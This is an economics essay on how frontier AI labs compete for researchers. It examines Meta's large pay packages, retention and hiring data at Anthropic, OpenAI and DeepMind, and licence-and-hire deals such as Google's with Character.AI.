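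Improvements by competitors explain only part of the change, because Meta also fell sharply against a rival model that hadn't changed. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 61, one point below Muse Spark 1.3. On the new index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in late October, the same OpenAI model scored 57, 13 points above Muse Wonder.

One possible reason is that the new index relies more on long, realistic work, such as writing code changes that a software project's maintainer would accept. In April, Meta had admitted to weaknesses in this kind of work. Meta may also have tuned its models to public tests, which would help less on the new index because 60% of it uses questions or answers that developers cannot see. Its conduct with Llama 4 makes the suspicion reasonable, but a low score on new tests doesn't prove it. Some of the fall could also come from differences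 between the two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3.

Meta does much better on price. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the index, while the OpenAI and xAI models with the same score cost about $0.95. Muse Ember, a small model Meta released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Zuckerberg had said in July that the company was aiming for strong models "at very low cost", so the low cost is at least partly deliberate. Meta has good reason to keep costs down because it wants to serve billions of people free of charge.

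### Would Meta have caught up anyway?

Meta spent far more on computing equipment than on researchers in 2025. Even if all 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo received $300 million each over four years, which is almost certainly too high, they would have cost $825 million a year, equal to about 1.2% of the roughly $70 billion that Meta planned to invest that year. Anyone who credits the researchers with the improvement has to explain why that investment didn't cause it.

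The best evidence that the researchers helped is Meta's claim that its new methods match the ability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve of performance against compute, and calculated how much compute each recipe needs to reach a given level. More chips alone can't produce that result, although they let researchers run more experiments. The timing also fits, since Meta says it rebuilt its methods over the nine months before the launch, a period that began just as the recruits arrived.

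Still, Meta made the measurement itself and compared the new methods with a model widely seen as disappointing, so a team that only copied what the best labs already did would also have shown a large gain. Thousands of existing employees worked on the rebuild too, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of the gain came from the few dozen new hires.

Some Chinese labs, which are a rough comparison, reached similar scores without any reported pay packages of this size. In April Muse Spark was ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. By July GLM-5.2 had tied with Muse Spark 1.1 at 51, and in September GLM-5.3 scored 60, just behind Meta. On the new index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, two points more than Muse Wonder did in November.

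These companies show that a lab can get this far without paying anyone $300 million, but not that Meta could have done so in early 2025. Z.ai and Moonshot already had teams that worked well together. Meta's existing team had just produced Llama 4 with one of the largest computing budgets in the world, which suggests that more chips wouldn't have been enough. The recruits probably sped Meta up, perhaps by a few months or perhaps by more than a year.

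### Was it worth the money?

Meta's spending arguably succeeded, because in 17 months the company went from a failed model to one within four points of the leader. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 6% on the day it released Muse Spark, which suggests that investors were pleased. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that is a gain of over $60 billion, many times the cost of the recruits. Other news may have moved the price that day, and investors may have been responding to Meta's whole AI plan. Still, the investment banks' shares fell when they announced a star hire, while Meta's rose.

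Getting a good model sooner is worth a lot to a company with so much equipment. If the $70 billion bought equipment that lasts five years, it costs about $1.2 billion a month. If half of that equipment would otherwise have been running models that few people wanted, each month of delay would waste about $580 million. At that rate, the full $3.3 billion for 11 maximum packages would pay for itself if the recruits brought a good model forward by six months.

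The case that the spending failed starts with Meta's position in November, when it was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and no better than a Chinese lab with far less money. Hiring away OpenAI's researchers also did no visible lasting damage to OpenAI, which had the second-best model more than a year later. Some of the people Meta hired at great expense have already left with whatever they learned there. Yu can now use that knowledge in a company of his own, within the limits of his contract.

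The calculation also leaves out Scale AI. If the whole $14.3 billion was the price of hiring Wang and his colleagues, the recruits would have to save Meta another two years, which is hard to believe when Z.ai was only months behind. But Meta still owns nearly half of Scale. If that stake has kept three-quarters of its value, the loss is about $3.6 billion, and the break-even point rises from six months to about a year. The researchers' packages are therefore fairly easy to justify, but the Scale deal may not be.

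## What do researchers want besides money, and which labs keep them?

Meta made some of the highest offers in the industry, yet Tulloch at first refused to join and several recruits left within about a year. Besides money, researchers care about what they work on, who their colleagues are and whether they approve of the company's aims. A lab that does well on these points should be able to hire them for less, and economists have tried to estimate how much less.

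### How much is a good job worth?

A compensating differential is the pay that a worker gives up for a job with features they value, or demands for a job without them. Sherwin Rosen, who developed the basic theory of superstars, also wrote a well-known account of this idea in 1986. Suppose an open lab lets its researchers publish their findings, while a secretive lab doesn't. A researcher who values publishing at *v* dollars a year will choose the open lab if

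*w*(open) + *v* > *w*(secretive)

where *w* is the yearly pay at each lab. If *v* is $400,000, the open lab can pay almost $400,000 less and still hire this person.

The discount also depends on how many people the lab needs. Suppose five equally good researchers value publishing at $900,000, $700,000, $400,000, $100,000 and nothing. If the open lab pays everyone the same and needs three of them, it can pay about $400,000 less than its rival. If it needs all five, it has to match the rival's pay. A lab that grows quickly will therefore save less on each researcher, because it runs out of the people who care most about what it offers.

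Measuring *v* is difficult because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so a simple comparison of salaries would suggest that freedom costs nothing. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) solved this by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs in 1998 and 1999. Of these, 66 had received at least two research offers. Their 166 offers had an average salary of a little over $60,000.

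Across all the offers, permission to publish made almost no difference to salary. But when Stern compared offers made to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. The gap remained after Stern accounted for stock options, bonuses and chances of promotion. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 said the best-paid one gave them the most freedom to choose projects.

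These biologists probably gave up some pay in order to publish, but the 25% estimate is uncertain. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, and the salary analysis covered only 123 offers, so the estimate depends on about a dozen jobs that didn't allow it. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount became smaller and only marginally significant. The abstract of the later journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* still reports lower pay for more scientific jobs but no longer mentions 25%.

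It is also unclear how the discount would change at a frontier researcher's level of pay. If publishing is worth a fixed sum, such as the $15,000 to $20,000 a year that Stern's biologists gave up, it hardly matters next to an offer of $75 million a year. If it is worth a fixed share of pay, such as a quarter, it would be worth almost $19 million a year to someone with that offer. The second possibility could hold because an extra million dollars makes little difference to the life of someone who already has fifty million. Nobody has published a study like Stern's for AI labs.

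### Staff who want the employer to succeed

Publishing helps a researcher's own reputation. Some people also want their employer's project to succeed for its own sake, and *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how this affects pay. Besley and Ghatak had schools, hospitals and charities in mind, but they say the model can also apply to for-profit companies.

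In the model, a worker's effort *e* equals the probability that a project succeeds, and the effort costs the worker *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus *b* and also some personal satisfaction, worth *m*. The worker chooses the effort that makes *e*(*b* + *m*) − *e*²/2 as large as possible, which gives

*e* = *b* + *m*

Satisfaction therefore increases effort exactly as much as a bonus of the same value would. If success is worth *V* to the employer, its expected profit is (*b* + *m*)(*V* − *b*), and the most profitable bonus is

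*b* = (*V* − *m*)/2

An employer whose staff share its mission can pay a smaller bonus and still get more effort. If *m* is larger than *V*, the employer pays no bonus.

If a rival's offer is tempting enough, the employer has to raise the bonus to √(2*u*) − *m*, where *u* is the rival job's value to the worker after subtracting the effort it takes. In the table's example, success is worth $60 million to the lab and $20 million to the researcher who shares its mission. The example measures money in units of $100 million and includes no fixed salary.

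| Researcher | Rival's offer | Bonus for success | Chance of success | Lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | None | $30 million | 30% | $9 million |
| Shares the mission | None | $20 million | 40% | $16 million |
| Wants only money | Worth $12.5 million | $50 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Shares the mission | Worth $12.5 million | $30 million | 50% | $15 million |

The rival's offer forces the lab to pay both researchers more, but the one who shares the mission is still much cheaper to keep. If the rival's offer rose to $18 million, the lab would make no profit from the researcher who wants only money and $12 million from the other. So a lab with a popular mission can keep bidding after other labs would have to stop. But it still has to raise pay as rival offers rise, and the $20 million it saves becomes a smaller part of the bonus.

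Besley and Ghatak assume in their model that employers can see which workers share their mission, but a real AI lab has to guess. They also warn about "mission drift", when an employer changes its aims after people have joined. Staff who cared about the old aims then lose some motivation, and the employer finds it harder to recruit people like them.

### What AI researchers say they want

The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that researchers look for compute, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to work in their own way, among other things. Many also believe they are reshaping the world economy, so status and ideology matter to them.

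Some of the things researchers want besides money also make them more productive. A researcher with more chips can test more ideas, get better results and ask for higher pay in the next job. Good colleagues have the same effect. So even if researchers accepted lower pay for more compute, that wouldn't show that they care little about money, because they might be accepting less now to earn more later.

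Freedom to publish is also valuable in two ways, and it was once a large part of Google DeepMind's appeal. A former engineer told Nolan that most people who joined before ChatGPT's release had wanted to work in a research lab, and that the company then asked them to build products for Google.

People also follow colleagues they trust. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on proteins, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, soon made the same move. Meta had already hired groups of colleagues from OpenAI.

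Safety also matters to some researchers. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over similar concerns. Leike's case is good evidence that safety can affect where someone works, because publicly criticising a powerful former employer is risky. But most people who change jobs never explain why in public, and those who moved for the money have little reason to say so.

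### Who stays and who leaves?

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of new employees were still at each company two years after joining. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, the companies lost about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of the remaining group each year.

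The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period, chance alone could easily move its figure by three percentage points either way. The gap between those two companies and OpenAI is more convincing. DeepMind's figure may also partly reflect its contracts, since Nolan (2025) reports that the company barred some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they left.

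SignalFire counted all employees, including lawyers and sales staff, and it counted Meta as a whole because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. Most of the people included in Meta's 64% therefore did not work on frontier research. The data are also old. *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Anthropic employees in the study had joined between 2021 and early 2023. They had completed their two years before Meta started making nine-figure offers, so Anthropic's 80% doesn't measure how well it kept staff in the face of those offers.

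Ordinary technology companies also keep most of their engineers. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%, presumably per year, which is slightly lower than the rate for Anthropic's recruits. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because people are more likely to leave a job in the first two years than later, but it suggests that Anthropic's 80% retention rate is good but not extraordinary.

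SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Part of this gap comes from company size. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and every engineer had the same small chance of switching to the other company, five would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to DeepMind. Anthropic was also growing quickly and had more new jobs to offer relative to its size. These two effects probably don't explain the whole ratio, but because of them, 11 to 1 doesn't measure how much more researchers like Anthropic.

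Zeki Data's newer figures, from August 2026, cover only research and advanced-engineering staff, which makes them more useful here. Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3, according to Nolan. Meta's figure is for 2025, and the other two seem to be as well. DeepMind hired about 12 people per departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

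These ratios look like measures of loyalty, but they depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose that a lab starts the year with *N* researchers, a share *d* of them leave, and the total grows by a share *g*. The lab has to hire *dN* people to replace those who left and *gN* people to grow, so the number of hires for each exit is

(*g* + *d*)/*d* = 1 + *g*/*d*

Zeki also estimated how much each lab's research and engineering staff had grown per year since 2022. The table shows what the ratio would be if every lab lost 15% of its researchers each year.

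| Lab | Growth per year | Hires per exit if 15% leave | Hires per exit in Zeki's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 11.1 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2.8 | about 2 |

Growth alone would make Anthropic's ratio four times as high as DeepMind's, even if researchers were equally likely to leave both, but it can't explain everything. Solving the formula for the exit rate gives *g*/(ratio − 1), which is about 7% a year for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. SignalFire's older figures imply 11% and 18%. Both sets of data therefore suggest that OpenAI loses people at about two or three times Anthropic's rate.

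The same calculation gives 27% for DeepMind, but that is probably too high because it combines average growth over several years with a ratio of hires to exits from a single quarter. If DeepMind's growth has slowed to 12% a year, two hires for each exit would mean that only 12% of its researchers leave each year. Slower hiring could also explain the fall in the ratio from 12 to 2, with no increase in departures. In April 2023, Google merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind. If Zeki counted the people who transferred as new hires, the earlier ratio of 12 was too high.

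Anthropic's exit rate may also be low because many employees are waiting for their shares to vest. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of its employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring alone could explain this, since a staff that grows by 152% a year doubles in nine months, and half of them would be that new even if nobody ever left. If Anthropic's shares vest on the usual schedule, most of its staff would get none by leaving now, which gives them a strong reason to stay whatever they think of its mission.

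Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, though many of the most senior researchers have those titles. Losing one of them could matter more than losing twenty of the people Zeki counted.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic recruits on its mission and Meta is famous for its pay, so the gap between them should be larger if mission attracted people far more than money. Meta may have had more jobs to fill, but these figures give little support to the idea that researchers in general prefer a mission to money.

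### Does Anthropic's mission beat money?

Anthropic is the usual example of a lab that keeps people through its mission. The company says it exists to secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. When Meta tried to hire its staff in 2025, most of them stayed, even though Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match offers to individual employees because that would be unfair to colleagues who were just as good.

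This is weaker evidence than it seems, because staying was also very lucrative. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*) and at $965 billion by late May (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). A researcher with $10 million of shares in February therefore had about $25 million three months later, ignoring dilution from new shares. If the $965 billion includes the $65 billion that investors had just put in, the researcher's shares were worth a little under $24 million after dilution.

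That is a gain of roughly $14 million in three months, without a raise or a negotiation. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra shares to stop them from joining Ilya Sutskever's startup. To hire the Anthropic researcher, a rival would have had to replace any unvested shares and convince the researcher that its own shares would rise as fast.

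When Anthropic listed in November, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The typical employee had much less, because early staff held most of the shares. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of roughly 5,300 employees had more than $10 million. That puts the median stake somewhere near $10 million, about 25 times the median yearly pay of a research scientist at Meta in 2025.

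Employees couldn't know in 2025 that this would happen. Someone who refused a huge offer from Meta took a risk, since Anthropic's shares might have become worthless. But a person who believed Anthropic would build the best models had two reasons to stay. The company would have more influence over how AI developed, and its shares would be worth more. We can't tell from the decision to stay which reason mattered.

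Anthropic's founders provide somewhat better evidence, because all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They seem to care about more than their own comfort, although they would still keep $5 billion of every $25 billion, and the company had to become valuable before they had much to give. Founders are also a poor guide to the views of someone who joined in 2026. Besley and Ghatak point out that people who care about a cause may prefer working for it to earning money elsewhere and donating it, but Anthropic's employees can work for the cause and donate what they earn there.

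A better test may come when employees can freely sell their shares. Someone with $40 million in the bank has little financial need to keep working, and gives up only unvested shares by leaving. If Anthropic still loses only about 7% of its researchers a year, the mission or the work must be keeping many of them. If the rate triples, the shares were probably more important. Stern's method would also help, since many researchers receive offers from several labs at once, and a survey could record the terms of each offer and which one they accepted.

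Anthropic's pay policy has another advantage unrelated to its mission. According to Axios' *Scoop*, candidates can't negotiate their offers. If a lab matches outside offers, every employee has a reason to seek one, and the lab can end up giving raises to hundreds of people who never meant to leave. A firm rule removes that incentive and makes it harder for people to resent a colleague's pay. The drawback is that the lab loses anyone who gets a much better offer and doesn't care enough about the mission to stay. Anthropic could maintain the rule in 2025 and 2026 because its share price was rising so fast. A lab with a falling share price would find that much harder.

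### Can a lab tell who believes in its mission?

A source told Axios that by August 2026 Amodei had begun to doubt whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. People made fun of this online, according to The Next Web. The engineer Gergely Orosz said Anthropic had little reason to be surprised, since it reportedly pays more than any other lab. Company filings don't clearly support this, because OpenAI's British arm recorded a higher cost per employee than Anthropic did. But Amodei's worry is reasonable whichever lab pays most, because a company that more than doubles its staff each year will soon have hired most of the qualified people who care deeply about its mission, just as the open lab needs its fourth and fifth researchers.

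Anthropic tries to identify people who believe in its mission through an interview about its culture. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Interviewers don't follow a fixed script, and other applicants remember a milder question about giving up revenue for safety. Two former employees said the question was new, although posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, suggest that interviewers were already using it in 2025.

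But applicants who don't share the mission can also give the right answer. Some applicants pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, according to Fortune (2026), and the head of one coaching company says the price makes sense when coaching can raise a salary by $200,000. Suppose half of the qualified applicants share the mission, and 90% of them pass the interview, compared with 60% of the others. Believers then make up 60% of those who pass, up from 50% of those who applied, and if coaching helps everyone to pass, the share stays at 50%.

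It can also reject the wrong people. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. That applicant may have been more trustworthy than someone who had rehearsed a more welcome answer.

Lower pay would be a more reliable test of motives, because only people who value something else about the job would accept it. But a lab that paid too little would lose good researchers who care moderately about safety, and it would have to compete with rivals' offers on mission alone. Anthropic instead pays very well and asks about motives, so it can expect to attract people who come for the money as well as people who come for the mission.

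A company can also show commitment by giving up money. Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted use of its models, and it limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios points out that these decisions may not have reduced its revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, for example, Anthropic's Claude app became the most downloaded in the United States. Researchers therefore can't treat these decisions as clear proof that the company would sacrifice profit for safety. Amodei has admitted that commercial pressure makes it hard to keep to the company's values, and mission drift usually starts with that kind of pressure.

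Amodei also tries to use hiring to change other labs. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's policies persuaded them. He says that after a competitor has heard the same reason about five times, it often adopts the policy. If this works, it will make Anthropic's own recruiting harder, because a lab can hire people for less only while it offers something its rivals don't. Amodei presumably considers that a good trade. His account is the only evidence that the tactic works, and competitors may have changed their policies for other reasons.

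### What did Google DeepMind's researchers leave behind?

DeepMind has restricted something researchers value, the freedom to publish their work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a stricter internal review of research papers and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed useful techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing. It also organised more of its work around Gemini, Google's main family of models.

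If Stern's 25% applied to DeepMind and the company banned publishing, it would have to raise pay by a third, because a researcher who would accept $75 with the right to publish would want $100 without it. For 1,000 researchers who each earn $1 million, that would cost $333 million a year. A six-month delay should cost much less than a ban. A lab that spends $20 billion a year on research compute might well decide that keeping its methods from competitors is worth more than the extra pay, so the rule could make sense for Google even if it drives some researchers away.

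Many people left DeepMind in 2026. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence. Jumper and Noam Shazeer left a day apart in June, Jumper for Anthropic and Shazeer for OpenAI. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found the startup Discovery Loop. On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab to become its chairman.

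But some of the figures about these losses are less dramatic than they appear. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year since the paper came out in 2021, close to the rate at which new employees left Anthropic in SignalFire's data. The number of language-model specialists at DeepMind was growing, although Zeki reports a net loss of expertise in this area. Specialists in these models, or in models that also handle images and sound, made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, but DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. For every 100 departures, it lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. The new specialists may be less experienced than those who left.

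The publication rules also probably don't explain most of the exits. Nearly 40% of the people who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which keep many of their own methods secret, so they can't have moved mainly for the freedom to publish. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration that Google was behind in the race, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been public for two decades, so its shares are unlikely to rise as fast as a startup's.

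The publication rules are a better explanation for the people who started companies, since founders can choose their own research. But founders also own a large part of the company. Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable Intelligence in its first funding round and now value it at $5.1 billion. If Silver kept even a fifth of the shares, they would be worth about $1 billion on paper. Google could have offered him more freedom or more money, but it would have struggled to match both.

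## Can a company buy a whole team, and can rivals stop it?

Google has lost many individual researchers, but it has also hired whole teams. Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired teams through licence-and-hire deals, in which a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the startup. The largest deal cost about $20 billion, far more than any pay package Meta offered.

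### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The buyer pays for a licence to use the startup's technology and offers jobs to the people it wants. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can still license the technology to others. The startup passes much of the fee on to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the staff they had paid for. It carries on with the remaining employees.

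Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI paid both investors and employees. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the previous funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Employees got cash for their vested shares at the same valuation and would get more as the rest vested, according to a news report reproduced on the site techyes. About 20% of the staff went to Google, and the others came to own the company after it bought out its investors. These last details are less certain because they come from Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a forum summary of a Financial Times article.

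The technology may be worth little to the buyer. Google already had language models, and Character.AI stopped developing new ones after its deal with Google. In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license software from Poolside, a startup that built AI models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* notes that Nvidia has not explained why the licence is worth that much. If the licence is worth nothing, Nvidia agreed to pay about $55 million for each person offered a job, before salaries.

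Hiring a whole team has advantages. The Wall Street analysts who moved with teammates kept up their performance better than those who moved alone, and a buyer that takes everyone doesn't have to work out who did the best work. Buying the startup outright would bring the same advantages, but a licence can avoid a merger review, which is its main attraction. In the United States, companies must report a large merger to the competition authorities and wait, usually for at least 30 days, and the authorities can sue to block it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* says that a licence followed by some hiring looks on paper like two normal business decisions.

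The buyer can also leave behind the staff and debts it doesn't want, though this doesn't remove every legal risk. Families who said Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children sued Google too, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies agreed in principle to settle.

### What happened to the startups

Most of the terms below come from a letter to the competition authorities by Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators who want closer scrutiny of such deals.

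| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What happened to the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Most of the staff | Turned to business customers |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team | Kept its chatbots, stopped building its own models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | The chief executive and other senior staff | Lost customers and cut jobs |
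| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and the research team | Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | The founder, the president and senior engineers | Raised money to rebuild |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Up to 109 staff, but not the founders | Stopped building frontier models |

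Meta's deal with Scale AI differs from the others because Meta bought a stake, without voting rights. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its valuation a year earlier. The deal then damaged Scale, and Meta shared in the loss through its stake. Google, Scale's largest customer, cut ties because it now saw Scale as part of a competitor. A lab's orders for training data can reveal what it wants its next model to do, so Scale's independence had been valuable. Within weeks Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

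Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, shows how much of its value a startup can lose when its people leave. Investors valued it at $6.9 billion in September 2025. After its deal with Nvidia, they valued what was left at $3.5 billion, although Groq still owned its technology. Competition from Nvidia, which now had the same technology and Groq's best engineers, probably explains part of the fall.

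Poolside was already in trouble when Nvidia made its offers. It had told investors in a letter that it had missed a six-week deadline to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. Nvidia made offers to a group almost as large as Poolside's whole technical team, which had fewer than 115 people in engineering and research. These researchers no longer had the chips to compete at the frontier, and Nvidia could give them more. Competition probably suffered less than when Nvidia hired the engineers of a healthy rival such as Groq.

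### What did Google get for $2.7 billion?

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, then helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Kahn (2026) writes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Shazeer was frustrated by how slowly Google was turning the chatbot into a product.

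Google brought both men back in August 2024. It made Shazeer a technical leader of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). In June 2026, after 22 months, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years" (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Dean and Vinyals left Google in August, so it lost all three leaders within about two months.

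The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* concludes that money "buys presence but not permanence". But Kahn writes that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the $2.7 billion deal, which means that most of the money went to other people and was never meant to keep him. Payments give someone a reason to stay only if they depend on staying, and Kahn presumes that any period Shazeer had to stay to be paid had ended.

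Google has also given some top researchers share awards that vest unusually fast, and Kahn thinks Shazeer probably had some. These awards help Google compete with Meta's offers, but they also mean that researchers lose less money if they resign.

Shazeer hasn't explained publicly why he left. Kahn doubts that money was the reason, since Shazeer was already very rich, but OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and could offer him a large gain. He may also have wanted to work on new model designs, which OpenAI had hired him to do.

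The deal could still have been worth the price. Spread over 22 months, $2.7 billion is about $1.5 billion a year. If Google spent $20 billion a year on research compute, Shazeer and the others from Character.AI had to make that compute about 7% more productive to justify the price. That's a lot for a small team, but plausible for one that included an inventor of the transformer. By the end of 2025 Google was one of the three leading labs, though thousands of other employees also worked on Gemini.

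It's too early to measure the damage from Shazeer's departure. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after he and John Jumper announced they were leaving, but stock markets were falling around the world at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's chances of having the best model again at zero, citing departures and poor use of compute. That was premature, because by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was only two points behind OpenAI's best model on Artificial Analysis' index, though Shazeer may have worked on it before he left.

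### Taking a startup apart one person at a time

A company that can't buy a startup can try to hire its people individually. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team that included about 20 people from OpenAI. Investors put in $2 billion that July, valuing the company at $12 billion. Meta's talks to buy the company failed, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta in October.

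In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Five employees left in one week, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder. By April Meta had hired five of the founding team, including the engineer who built the startup's first product (The Next Web, 2026). Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI in July after months of illness. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) describes her as choosing a more structured workplace. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, counts about 13 departures from the founding team, roughly a third of it.

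Some founding members had offers worth well over $100 million, but pay wasn't the only attraction. New labs lack the huge computing clusters of established ones, although they also have fewer customers competing with researchers for chips (Fortune, 2026). A former researcher suggested to Fortune that OpenAI also saw a chance to hurt the startup's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is speculation, but the suggested tactic resembles the Chinese company's attempt to recruit a competitor's ten most important people.

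None of the three co-founders stayed a full year with the lab that hired him away. Zoph had left OpenAI again by June, and Metz and Tulloch left in August and September.

Thinking Machines survived the departures. Its staff has grown to more than 150, and in July 2026 it released Inkling, then the strongest downloadable model from outside China. In January it had been seeking a valuation of $50 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported talks at $40 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company hoped to raise $5 billion to $6 billion. The departures may have lowered the valuation it could get, but investors were still discussing more than three times its July 2025 valuation.

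The startup also used methods that others had published. Inkling used the architecture of a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, and training data generated by another, Kimi K2.5. A lab that loses experienced people can replace some of their knowledge this way, though probably not enough to take the lead.

### Do people stay when a company buys their employer?

The largest study of this, Kim's *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), compares people whose employer was bought with people who chose to join the buyer. It uses US census and employment records on 3,700 purchases of young high-tech companies between 1990 and 2011, covering 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires who joined the same buyers in the same years. Kim matched the two groups by pay, age and sex, and left out founders and the earliest employees.

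In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years. The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave from the second year onward. Kim suggests they may have waited for the first large part of their shares to vest.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers didn't choose their new employer. To test this, he calculated the share of each company's former employees who had joined other startups. If the share was higher at the acquired company than at the buyer, he called the pair a mismatch. Acquired workers left much more often when there was a mismatch, but the mismatch made almost no difference to whether ordinary hires left, since they had known what they were joining.

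The study's main weakness is that its records don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job. Kim reduced the problem by including only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters. He also found that acquired workers who left were about as likely as other leavers to become unemployed, which suggests that buyers weren't simply firing them. But he couldn't see anyone's occupation or contract, and AI researchers in 2026 have far more offers than most of these workers had.

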